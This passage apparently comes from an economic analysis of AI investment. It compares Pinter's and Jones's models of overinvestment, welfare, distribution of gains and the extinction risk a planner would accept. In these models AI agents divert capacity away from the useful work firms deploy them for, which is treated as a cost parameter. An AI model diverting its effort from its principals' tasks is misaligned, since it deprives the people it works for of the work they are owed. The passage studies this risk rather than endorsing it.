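where q is the probability of the loss and s is the fraction of income that remains. With q = 10 per cent and s = 0.5, this is 0.95 at γ = 0, exactly 1 at γ = 1, and 1.10 at γ = 2. When γ is above 1, the danger therefore makes dividends more valuable, because they pay out when people badly need money.

Pinter's main result for an economy with one sector still holds with CRRA utility at any γ of zero or more. Firms install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would raise welfare. Each firm ignores three effects of its investment:

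- When all firms expand, wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and the agents divert more capacity.
- More diversion raises the risk of a common loss. Firms expect to keep less of their profits, which weakens the reward for useful work further.
- The loss itself becomes more likely.

All three effects are harmful, so the curvature parameter γ can change their size but not their direction. In Jones's model, the planner weighs a gain against a loss, and γ determines which is larger.

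The proof assumes a representative household (one that stands for the whole population) and markets in which people can insure against the common loss. It also requires that agents divert some capacity and that the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. It does not show how the amount of investment changes with γ.

It also does not cover Pinter's two-sector example, which uses logarithmic utility and can give the opposite result. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. AI agents in software firms then do more useful work, and total diversion can fall. When diversion falls, a small expansion of AI in the device sector raises welfare.

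### Who gains and who bears the risk

A representative household receives all wages and dividends and pays for all investment, so a transfer from workers to owners does not change its welfare. Pinter leaves open who would gain from AI investment and who would bear the costs of diversion.

In the one-sector example, removing a small amount of AI capacity saves installation costs worth 0.200 in utility per unit of capacity and reduces later welfare by 0.141, after allowing for the lower risk. The representative household gains 0.059. But the saving goes to the firms' owners, while wages are a fixed share of output. A worker who lives on wages alone therefore bears the later loss and receives none of the saving, unless the government compensates them.

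Jones points out that rich and poor people would also disagree about the original gamble. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If the annual extinction risk is 1 per cent and everyone's consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, the richer person would not run the AI at all. The average person would stop after 4.5 years and the poorer one after 11, a disagreement that a model with one average household leaves out.

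The acceptable risk also depends on how the gains are shared. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption and average consumption still grows by 10 per cent a year, but all the gains go to half the population. Everyone faces the same 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. At γ = 1, a planner who adds up both groups' utilities stops running the AI after about seven years and accepts a 7 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 33 per cent when everyone shares the growth. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of 1.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent under shared growth. The half of the population that gains nothing would not want to run the AI for even a day, whatever their γ.
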